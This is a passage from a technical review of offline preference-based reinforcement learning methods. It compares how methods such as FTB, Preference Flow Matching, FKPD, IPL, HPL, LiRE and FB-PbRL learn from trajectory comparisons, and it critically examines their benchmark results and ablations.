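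The run (4, 4, 4) is faster than any in the data, and a real robot might not be able to move that fast. The score doesn't account for whether a run is physically possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the generated steps with what the simulator would have produced, and found small errors that did not build up over a trajectory.

FTB contains a reward model, although it is meant to avoid inaccurate rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual MLP reward, summed over all steps, was the best scorer when there were few labels. The policy never receives the step rewards, so FTB doesn't depend on how the scorer divides the total among the steps. But errors in the total matter, because an overrated run becomes a target for the diffusion model and the policy may imitate it.

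Totals are usually easier to estimate than step rewards. On *halfcheetah-medium-replay*, the learned totals had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, compared with 0.68 for single steps, presumably because errors partly cancel in the sum. Zhang and colleagues' plots show two exceptions, both in Meta-World, although the paper claims that totals did better on every task. Totals had a lower correlation than single steps on button-press (0.56 against 0.60) and the same correlation on drawer-open (0.80).

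The 5% rule is also flawed because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. A score of 11 is 10% above a score of 10, but adding 100 to both reduces the difference to less than 1%. FTB would accept the new run in the first case and reject it in the second.

With scripted labels, Zhang and colleagues used only 15 comparisons for each locomotion dataset and 30 for each Meta-World task:

| Method | Six locomotion datasets | Five Meta-World tasks |
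|---|---|---|
| IQL with an MLP reward | 69.4 | 10% |
| IQL with varied MLP rewards (Shin and colleagues) | 79.5 | 37% |
| IQL with Preference Transformer | 70.9 | 33% |
| FTB | 85.5 | 70% |
| Imitating the best 10% of the data | 76.4 | 40% |
| IQL with the task reward | 90.3 | 61% |

Comparing FTB with the fifth row helps show what the generated trajectories add. The policy in that row imitated only recorded behaviour, but had the advantage of examples selected using the true reward. FTB still beat it by 15 to 25 points on each of the three medium-replay datasets. On the medium-expert datasets, where half the recordings already come from an expert, FTB averaged slightly less than that policy.

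The trajectories' returns fit this pattern, as FTB mostly brings weaker trajectories up to the level of the best recorded ones. On *hopper-medium-replay*, it raised the average return of the selected trajectories from 1,441 to 3,079, but the best return only from 3,189 to 3,295.

With Kim and colleagues' human labels, FTB averaged 77.4 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 63.7 for IQL with an MLP reward. This lead comes entirely from *hopper-medium-replay* and *hopper-medium-expert*, and FTB is about one point behind on the other seven. The MLP scores on those two datasets are the low 2023 results, which later teams far exceeded using an MLP and more labels.

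DTR's lead over FTB is also uncertain, because Tu and colleagues copied FTB's scores and the two methods learned from different human labels. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, FTB tied with C-DPR.

FTB needs about 36 hours and 23 GB of graphics memory per D4RL dataset, compared with 3 hours and 1 GB for Preference Transformer, but its final policy is small and fast. FTB also needs recordings of varied quality to form the blocks. On three Hopper datasets from the NeoRL benchmark, which have a narrower range of behaviour, it averaged 45, compared with 30 for IQL with an MLP reward and 54 for TD3BC with the task reward.

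### Moving sampled actions towards preferred ones

Preference Flow Matching (PFM), from *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024), also turns worse behaviour into better behaviour, but does so while the agent is acting. An existing policy proposes a short sequence of actions, and a second network corrects the sequence without changing the policy.

Flow matching is related to diffusion, but it can start from any kind of data instead of pure noise. Suppose $y^-$ and $y^+$ are the rejected and preferred action sequences from the same state. Training draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and computes a point between the two sequences:

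$$y_t = (1-t)\,y^- + t\,y^+.$$

The network receives this point (with a little added noise), $t$ and the state, and learns to predict the direction $y^+ - y^-$. If the rejected action is 2 and the preferred one is 5, then at $t = 0.5$ the network receives 3.5 and should output 3. To act, the agent samples a sequence from the policy and follows the predicted directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$.

PFM has no reward model and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. A wrong label teaches the network to move one action in the wrong direction, and correct labels for similar actions can partly offset this.

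The correction is limited because the network is trained to reproduce the distribution of the winners. If we ignore ties, a randomly drawn sequence wins half of its comparisons on average, so a sequence that wins a fraction $w$ of them is $2w$ times as common among the winners as in the original policy. Even a sequence that always wins becomes only twice as common. This protects the agent from overfitting to a few labels, but it also limits the improvement. The PFM paper proves that repeating the process would eventually leave only the best sequences, but every round needs labels for newly generated behaviour.

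The offline experiment covered 12 D4RL datasets with scripted labels. The original policy, trained by imitation, averaged 60.0, and PFM raised this to 63.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy's own probabilities to fit the comparisons, reached 62.5. PFM's lead over DPO is too small to mean much.

The average rose most clearly on the four medium datasets, from 61.1 to 67.9. On expert data, it rose only from 109.2 to 110.6. PFM learns to correct rejected sequences, and an expert policy rarely produces sequences like these.

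A policy that imitated only the preferred sequences averaged a surprisingly low 36.0. It scored only 38 on expert data, even though the preferred sequences there came from a near-expert policy. This baseline probably had a training problem, so its low score is weak evidence that learning a flow beats simple imitation.

The experiment was also not strictly offline, because the researchers sampled new action sequences from the policy and labelled them by their task reward, which presumably required a simulator.

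### Training a diffusion policy on the comparisons

A diffusion policy generates an action for the current state by denoising and can represent several distinct options. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a diffusion policy can learn both routes, while a policy with a single bell-shaped distribution may steer toward the middle.

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, by Shan, Fan and colleagues, introduces FKPD, which first trains a diffusion policy to imitate the whole dataset and then adjusts it to fit the preference comparisons. The exact probability that the policy produces a given segment is hard to compute, so FKPD uses the denoising error instead, with a lower error standing for a higher probability. DPR turns the same quantity into a reward, but in FKPD the network that produces the error also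 chooses the actions.

With $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the errors on the preferred and rejected segments, the preference loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\rho\,(E^- - E^+)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\rho$ sets the scale. Like C-DPR's objective, it depends only on a difference between errors. Errors of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore fit a label just as well as errors of 1.2 and 1.3, but in the second case the policy has become much less likely to produce either segment. Its new actions may be unlike any in the dataset.

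To prevent this, Shan and colleagues penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, the usual choice in DPO, averages over the new policy's behaviour, while forward KL averages over the behaviour of the original policy, which here stands for the recorded data. The part of forward KL that depends on the new policy amounts to its ordinary denoising loss on the dataset. The full loss becomes

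$$-\log \sigma\big(\rho\,(E^- - E^+ - \mu E_{\text{data}} + b)\big),$$

where $E_{\text{data}}$ is the average error on the dataset, $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty and $b$ is a constant. If $E_{\text{data}}$ is 0.25 in the first case above and 1.25 in the second, the first case now has the lower loss.

Reverse KL gives a loss that compares the new policy's errors with the original policy's. The original errors are fixed, so they only shift the preference term and don't stop all the new errors from rising together. This is a little surprising, because in theory reverse KL penalizes actions outside the data more heavily than forward KL does. Forward KL's advantage here seems to come from the approximations needed for a diffusion model, and might not carry over to other kinds of policy.

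Shan and colleagues measured how much the success rate or return changed in the second phase:

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Drawer Open | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Button Press | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| walker2d-medium-replay | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| hopper-medium-replay | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | +15% | −45% | −101% |

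Without a penalty, training on the comparisons made the policy worse on every task. A reverse KL penalty prevented this on the three Meta-World tasks but not on the locomotion tasks. Shan and colleagues plotted the denoising errors for two tasks. In both, the errors rose on preferred as well as rejected segments, whether training used reverse KL or no penalty, as the argument implies.

On six Meta-World tasks with scripted labels, FKPD averaged 71% success with both dense and sparse comparison sets. CPL, which trains an ordinary policy directly on the comparisons, averaged 67% with the dense set and 68% with the sparse one, and IQL with a learned reward averaged 56% and 63%. CPL lacks both FKPD's diffusion policy and its forward KL penalty, so these results don't separate the effects of the two.

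FKPD does not use a reward model on Meta-World. Each preference label makes every action in the preferred segment more likely, including any mistakes, and a wrong label makes the actions in the worse segment more likely.

On D4RL, Shan and colleagues added a Q-function, fitted to the comparisons, to filter the policy's candidate actions, so errors about single steps can affect the agent again. FKPD averaged 83.1 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 78.0 for CPL and 76.7 for IQL with a learned reward. More than four fifths of its lead over IQL comes from the Hopper replay dataset, where IQL's standard deviation was 34. Shan and colleagues write that FKPD beat CPL on five of the six datasets, but its scores are higher on four.

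*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) also trains a diffusion model on preferred and rejected actions, but without a judge. It labels an action as preferred when the action comes from a policy trained with a value function.

### Embeddings and attributes

A Decision Transformer needs a number as its target. OPPO, from *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), instead uses an embedding, a vector that summarises a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues describe its training objective as hindsight information matching, in which the policy learns to reproduce the behaviour that a given embedding summarises. Preference comparisons determine which embedding represents preferred behaviour, and the agent acts with that embedding as its target.

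OPPO has no reward model, so it can't give the wrong reward to a single step. But wrong labels shift its target embedding, and the agent may then imitate the wrong kind of behaviour throughout. OPPO is hard to compare with FTB or DTR because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues used it as a baseline.

*AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes behaviour by several attributes instead of one overall judgement. A transformer learns to score how strongly a trajectory shows each attribute. These scores serve as labels for a diffusion planner, which generates behaviour with the requested strengths. If one attribute is speed, for example, a user can ask for a moderate pace, which isn't possible with a reward that simply favours speed.

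The attribute model replaces the reward model, and its errors become wrong labels for the planner. If it scores leaning forward as speed, a user who asks for more speed may get a robot that leans forward.

### Learning a new task from comparisons in the input

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the comparisons themselves into a transformer's input. The transformer first trains on many related tasks, such as moving a robot hand to different points. For a new task, it receives a small amount of recorded behaviour with preference labels and adapts without changing its parameters, as a language model can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt.

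One version, called ICPO, uses comparisons between single actions. Given a state $s$ and a set of comparisons $D$, it trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(a^+ \mid s, D) - \lambda \log \pi(a^- \mid s, D)\big]\Big),$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred action, $a^-$ is the rejected one and $\beta$ sets the scale. If $\lambda$ were 1, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 would fit a label as well as 0.6 and 0.3. This is the same weakness that Shan and colleagues correct with their penalty. Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ below 1, so that raising the probability of the preferred action counts for more than lowering the other. ICPO needs no separate reward model, and because every label applies to one action, there is no credit to divide.

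Comparisons between whole trajectories bring back the credit assignment problem. For these comparisons, a second method, ICRG, trains a transformer to output a reward for every step by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each trajectory's total reward. An existing in-context learning method then trains on these rewards. Errors in the reward model can do harm both in the training data and when the model labels the recordings for a new task.

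Dong and colleagues tested ICPO and ICRG with scripted labels on a grid with a hidden goal and on the robot-hand task. On the robot-hand task with single-action labels, ICPO outperformed a transformer trained with true rewards and optimal actions. ICRG's results with trajectory labels were weaker. Its agents outperformed the recordings they received when those were of low or medium quality, and also beat agents trained online from scratch for 1,000 episodes.

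However, the single-action labels are unusually informative. The script tends to label the action with the higher advantage under the optimal policy as preferred, so the labels already depend on a solution to the task. A human judge would rarely know that much about a single movement.

A single trajectory label carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely goals, so most of what the transformer learns about a new goal must come from the trajectories. Partly trained agents at 30% and 80% of the best performance produced the robot hand's training data, so many of the movements probably already headed towards the goal. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much the preferences contribute.

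## Can methods without a transformer or diffusion reward match these results?

Methods without a transformer or diffusion reward have matched these results in several experiments. On eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets with human labels from Kim and colleagues, a carefully trained MLP reward averaged 83.7, compared with 79.2 for Preference Transformer. On Meta-World, changing the loss or the way comparisons are collected helped an MLP reward more than replacing it with a transformer did. The comparison with diffusion rewards is much less clear, because most of these alternatives appeared before DPR.

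### A value function already implies a reward

Offline algorithms such as IQL learn Q-values anyway, and Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, use them in place of a reward network. The Q-value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging this gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. For a fixed policy, each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one set of rewards. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts these implied rewards into the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

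Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and two segments have two steps each:

| Step | Q-value | Value of next state | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.40 |
| A, step 2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| B, step 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| B, step 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.10 |

The totals are 2.90 for A and 1.65 for B, so the model predicts a 0.78 probability that the judge prefers A. B has the higher Q-values, but most of its value comes from what happens after the segment. If the judge did prefer A, training raises the Q-values of A's actions and lowers those of B's. Training alternates this step with a separate update of $V$. The implied reward depends only on the current state and action, and a segment's score is a plain sum of these rewards, so IPL has the same credit assignment problem as an MLP reward.

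The rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which causes more trouble here than in the two-stage pipeline. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds 100 to every Q-value, so the labels don't stop the Q-values from growing. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise the square of the implied rewards. Without this penalty, the score fell from 74 to 10 on hopper-medium-replay and from 58 to 14 on can-mh.

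### An MLP reward with better training

Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with Preference Transformer and with their own MLP reward. They used Kim and colleagues' labels, 100 or 500 per dataset, and trained every agent with IQL. They ran IPL and their own MLP with five seeds and copied the other scores from the 2023 experiment. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

| | MLP, Kim and colleagues | MLP, Hejna and Sadigh | Preference Transformer | IPL | Task reward |
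|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four locomotion datasets | 62.4 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 79.1 | 84.4 |
| Four Robosuite datasets | 72.8 | 79.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| All eight | 67.6 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The most informative result is the 16-point difference between the two MLPs, which learned from the same labels. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the difference to careful tuning and to data augmentation, here training on random sections of each segment (for example, 64 of its 100 steps). In a separate test, training the reward network for too few or too many steps lowered the agents' success rate.

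The MLP's 4.5-point lead over the transformer is less certain. More than 90% of it comes from *hopper-medium-expert*, where the MLP scored 103 and the transformer 69 with a standard deviation of 34. Without that dataset, the MLP averages 81.0 and the transformer 80.7. Hejna and Sadigh also tuned their MLP but didn't retune the transformer. Still, even a tie shows that an MLP can match the transformer on these tasks without thousands of labels. The experiment didn't include AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest and clearest lead in 2023.

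IPL ties with Preference Transformer on average and varies less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 9.1. Hejna and Sadigh write that IPL matches or beats their MLP on six of the eight datasets, but that count includes scores up to 5% lower, and IPL scores higher on only two.

They also stress parameter count. Including the networks that train the agent, Preference Transformer uses 2.94 million parameters, the MLP pipeline 0.35 million and IPL 0.28 million. Most of the saving comes from leaving out the transformer, and much less from leaving out the reward network. Removing the reward network matters more when the system is tiny. With about 14,000 parameters each, IPL did better than an MLP pipeline, which needed more than twice as many to match it.

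Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that IPL can be unstable. The Q-function has to both fit the preferences and support a better policy, so the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Scores often peaked before the end of training. With early stopping, IPL would have beaten Preference Transformer on *hopper-medium-replay* too, but choosing the best stopping point requires testing the agent, which an offline setting doesn't allow.

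Other teams got worse results from IPL. On Choi and colleagues' eight Meta-World datasets, it averaged a 24% success rate with 500 scripted comparisons, while the MLP and Preference Transformer each reached about 41%. IPL shows that a separate reward network isn't necessary, but it isn't a dependable replacement for one.

### Skipping rewards altogether

DPPO (Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization; An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy to get a high score when its actions agree with preferred segments and a low score when they agree with rejected ones. It doesn't need per-step rewards or a Q-function, and it is unrelated to the diffusion method with the same abbreviation. Such a method can still use a large network to predict preferences, so having no reward model doesn't by itself make the system smaller.

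DPPO's results depend heavily on the dataset. On the Meta-World datasets of Choi and colleagues, it averaged 15% with 500 comparisons, the lowest of the methods they tested. On *box-close* with expert data, it reached 41%, compared with 15% for the MLP and 2% for Preference Transformer. With human labels on the Adroit pen task, it scored 76 on the human dataset and 75 on the cloned one. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) list these two scores in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, copied from the DPPO paper. Both are far above what some teams got from an MLP or a transformer reward on the same task, although much of the gap may come from how those teams trained their baselines.

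### Rewards that depend on the future

Judges see how an action turned out before they choose. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes the reward depend on the future, unlike Preference Transformer, which uses the past.

They motivate this with a gamble. An agent can take a risky action, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, or a safe action, which always leads to a neutral state. The safe action is better on average. The preference dataset contains four comparisons:

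| Preferred segment | Rejected segment | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, good outcome | Safe | 2 |
| Risky, good outcome | Risky, bad outcome | 1 |
| Safe | Risky, bad outcome | 1 |

The risky action occurs five times in these comparisons and has a good outcome in three of them, a much higher rate than in the environment. If all rewards start at zero, each comparison pushes the reward of every step in the winner up by 0.5 and of every step in the loser down by 0.5. These pushes add up to +0.5 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe one, so the standard model begins by favouring the risky action.

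Gao, Fang and colleagues fitted the standard model 500 times with different random seeds. Every run predicted all four labels correctly, but almost half gave the risky action the higher reward. We would expect a similar share if the labels didn't determine which action gets the higher reward, so the experiment is better evidence that credit assignment is ambiguous than that lucky outcomes consistently mislead the model.

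Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) gives the risky action a different reward for each outcome. It fits these conditional rewards to the labels, then averages them using how likely each outcome is in the unlabelled data. In this invented solution, both models assign totals of 3 to a lucky gamble, −1 to an unlucky one and 0 to the safe choice:

| | Standard reward | HPL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 1 | 1.5 if lucky, −0.5 if unlucky; average −0.3 |
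| Good state | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bad state | −2 | −0.5 |
| Safe action and neutral state | 0 | 0 |

HPL now gives the risky action a lower reward than the safe one. But with the standard rewards, an agent that looks one step further would also avoid the gamble. The expected total after the risky action is $1 + 0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.6$ with the standard rewards and $-0.3 + 0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.6$ with HPL's. Whenever both models fit the same totals, the agent's expected undiscounted return is the same under both.

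Gao, Fang and colleagues accept that an agent could still find the best policy with the standard rewards. But HPL's rewards may be easier to learn from, because the reward for the decision already includes the average outcome. An agent with poor value estimates would then have less to learn.

### HPL still uses a transformer

HPL still uses a sequence model. It compresses the next five steps into a vector of 128 numbers using a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to encode data compactly and reconstruct it. The encoder is a three-layer GPT-style transformer with a reversed causal attention mask, so each step can attend only to itself and later steps.

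The transformer learns from unlabelled recordings. The reward model is an MLP that learns from preferences and takes the state, the action and the encoded future as input. To label the dataset, another small network generates 20 likely futures for each state and action, and HPL averages the rewards over them. The final reward depends only on the current state and action, so an ordinary agent can use it.

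The locomotion experiments use the labels of Kim and colleagues, and the Meta-World experiments use 500 scripted comparisons per task. Gao, Fang and colleagues trained all the models themselves, using five seeds. Advantage weighted actor-critic (AWAC) is another offline algorithm.

| | MLP | Preference Transformer | IPL | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four locomotion datasets, IQL | 77.7 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 90.0 |
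| Four locomotion datasets, AWAC | 64.2 | 79.1 | 45.1 | 89.7 |
| Four Meta-World tasks, AWAC | 55% | 35% | 50% | 64% |

HPL's average locomotion score is about 10 points higher than Preference Transformer's with both IQL and AWAC. The consistent averages are encouraging, but two thirds of the lead comes from *hopper-medium-expert* with IQL, while most of it comes from *hopper-medium-replay* with AWAC.

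HPL's very large lead on the pen task is harder to believe, and weak baselines probably account for much of it. With IQL on *pen-human*, HPL scored 71, the MLP 14 and Preference Transformer 11. Even a policy that just imitated the preferred segments beat the MLP and the transformer there. Pang and colleagues, also using IQL on that dataset but with crowd labels, got 57 from an MLP and 62 from a transformer.

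Gao, Fang and colleagues averaged 5 or 20 separately trained MLP rewards to test whether HPL does well only because averaging over 20 futures smooths out errors. These ensembles did worse than HPL. Looking further ahead helped HPL at first, but its success rates became erratic or fell when the encoder had to represent too many steps.

The implementation notes by Gao, Fang and colleagues support the idea that a positive reward helps a robot stay upright more directly than the formulas alone do. Agents did much worse on some locomotion tasks without a final layer that restricts the sign or range of the reward. Gao, Fang and colleagues suspect that negative rewards were the cause, so on Hopper and Walker2d they used a ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero, for the MLP, Preference Transformer and HPL. They don't report scores with and without the ReLU.

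### Ranked lists instead of separate pairs

In the usual dataset, each comparison involves two new segments. LiRE, a method by Choi and colleagues, uses fewer segments and compares each one several times to produce a ranked list.

LiRE inserts each new segment into a ranked list by binary search. If the list has seven segments, the judge first compares the new one with the fourth. If the new one is better, the judge compares it with the sixth, and then with the fifth or seventh. Three answers are enough to find its place, which determines how it compares with all seven segments. If the judge calls two segments equal, they share a place.

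This assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Choi and colleagues limited each list to 100 comparisons, so 500 comparisons gave five lists. Each answer produced about 11 labelled pairs on average, or more than 5,000 in total. The lists contained only about 240 different segments, while 500 independent pairs would contain 1,000.

The lists also indicate how strong a preference is. If A is far above B and C is only slightly above B, there are many segments between A and B but few between C and B, so the reward model can learn that the gap between A and B is larger.

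LiRE also uses the linear version of the Bradley-Terry formula. The ablations make it possible to compare this change with the lists and with a transformer on four Meta-World tasks, all with 500 scripted comparisons and IQL:

| Reward model | Comparisons | Formula | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Independent pairs | Exponential | 30% |
| Preference Transformer | Independent pairs | Exponential | 44% |
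| MLP | Independent pairs | Linear | 49% |
| MLP | Ranked lists | Linear | 73% |

On four of the tasks, switching to a transformer adds 13 points, changing the formula adds 19, and adding the lists brings another 24. But on the other four, the transformer scores 12 points below the MLP. The lists also help less with the usual exponential formula than with the linear one, adding 12 points rather than 23 on the three tasks with complete results, so better labels don't account for all of LiRE's gain.

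In a small test with human labels, one of the authors made 200 comparisons for each method on a new button-pressing dataset. Using lists instead of independent pairs raised the success rate from 38% to 78% with the exponential formula and from 43% to 91% with the linear formula. These gains are large, but they come from one task and one judge, who knew the method.

Several people can't work on the same ranked list at once, because each question depends on the previous answer. Researchers also can't turn an existing set of unrelated pairs into long lists. The human-labelled pen datasets consist of such pairs, and Yang, Hsu and colleagues got scores of only 5 and 14 on them with LiRE.

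### Choosing which pairs to label

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep pairwise comparisons but choose the pairs more carefully. An obvious strategy is to ask about pairs where several reward models disagree. This helped an MLP in Yuan and colleagues' side experiment, but on Choi and colleagues' Meta-World datasets, a similar strategy averaged 43% with 500 comparisons, only 2 points more than choosing pairs at random.

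Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that disagreement about rewards can lead to questions about behaviour that has no bearing on the best policy. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function for each reward model and looks for disagreement between the values. For value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, it selects the trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

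If $V_i$ gives the two trajectories values of 10 and 4 and $V_j$ gives them 6 and 7, the result is $|4 - (-3)| = 7$. The value functions rank the trajectories in opposite orders, so a judge's answer would be useful. If $V_j$ instead gives values of 16 and 10, the result is 0. Both functions then put the first trajectory ahead by 6, so the answer would do little to decide between the functions.

OPRIDE also uses a smaller discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. Yang, Hu and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons. The method changes both the choice of pairs and the agent's training, so its overall score can't show how much each contributes, but their ablations address the two separately. A judge has to be available during reward learning, because every answer affects which pair comes next.

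Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, avoid new labels entirely by transferring preferences from other tasks, but their agent then learns online.

### Learning what behaviour is possible before asking for preferences

FB-PbRL, by Yang, Hsu and colleagues, learns from unlabelled recordings before it has a reward, whereas most methods use them only afterwards. It first learns from the recordings how actions lead to future states, and only then uses preferences to decide which future states are desirable.

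It trains two networks without labels. One, $B$, turns a state into a vector of features. The other, $F$, takes a state, an action and a task vector $z$. The product of $F$ and $B$ predicts how often the agent will visit a given state later, with later visits discounted, if it follows the policy for task $z$. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B$, and $z$ sets the weights. The Q-value is then simply

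$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) \cdot z.$$

This stage trains policies for many values of $z$ at once, so the preferences are needed only to identify the right $z$, which is usually a few hundred numbers. To compare two segments, FB-PbRL averages the features over each segment and takes the dot product of the averages with $z$ to get a score. For example, if the two features are speed and height, segment A might average (0.8, 0.1) and segment B (0.3, 0.4). With $z = (1, 0)$, their scores are 0.8 and 0.3, and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.62.

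The method avoids training a large reward network on a few labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward model, but the method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, and $z$ contains the weights of a linear reward. In its full form, it also adjusts $F$ and $B$ while it searches for $z$.

The main experiment tests FB-PbRL on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task. The recordings come from an agent that explored without any task, so they contain little good behaviour. FB-PbRL averages a return of 701. Shin and colleagues' disagreement method is the best of the five baselines with an average of 375, while LiRE averages 257 and DPPO 193. The comparison doesn't include a transformer or diffusion reward.

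In an ablation, Yang, Hsu and colleagues combined the learned features with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and averaged 617 over the three locomotion domains. Their full method averaged 754 and the method of Shin and colleagues averaged 387, so the version with the ordinary reward model kept nearly two thirds of the improvement. That share includes the effect of the features and of a different way of training the agent, which may matter a lot when the data contain little behaviour worth imitating.

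FB-PbRL needs few labels once it has the features. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the return by only about 10%. With human labels, it scored 70 on *pen-human* and 89 on *pen-cloned*, compared with 76 and 75 for DPPO. On button pressing, it reached 71% and LiRE reached 70%, although Choi and colleagues themselves reported 91% for LiRE with human labels on this task.

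### Separating architecture, loss, labels and representation

LiRE's ablations come closest to separating the effects of individual changes, because one team varied the loss and the type of comparison independently while keeping the MLP and the agent algorithm fixed. Both changes made a large difference. For architecture, the fairest comparison in these papers is by Gao, Fang and colleagues, who gave the MLP and Preference Transformer the same labels and final layer. On locomotion, the transformer was ahead by 3 points with IQL and 15 with AWAC, but on Meta-World with AWAC it was 20 points behind. A transformer can therefore help, but not reliably, and its benefit depends on both the agent algorithm and the task.

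HPL's results are harder to attribute to one cause because it adds information about the future, a transformer and training on unlabelled data at once. It looks only five steps ahead, so an MLP could probably encode those steps too, and testing one would show whether the transformer matters. FB-PbRL has a similar problem because it changes both the representation and the agent's training.

AntMaze is the largest gap in this evidence. Hejna and Sadigh, Gao, Fang and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues all leave it out of their main comparisons. The best evidence that an MLP can match the transformer on AntMaze is therefore still the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues.
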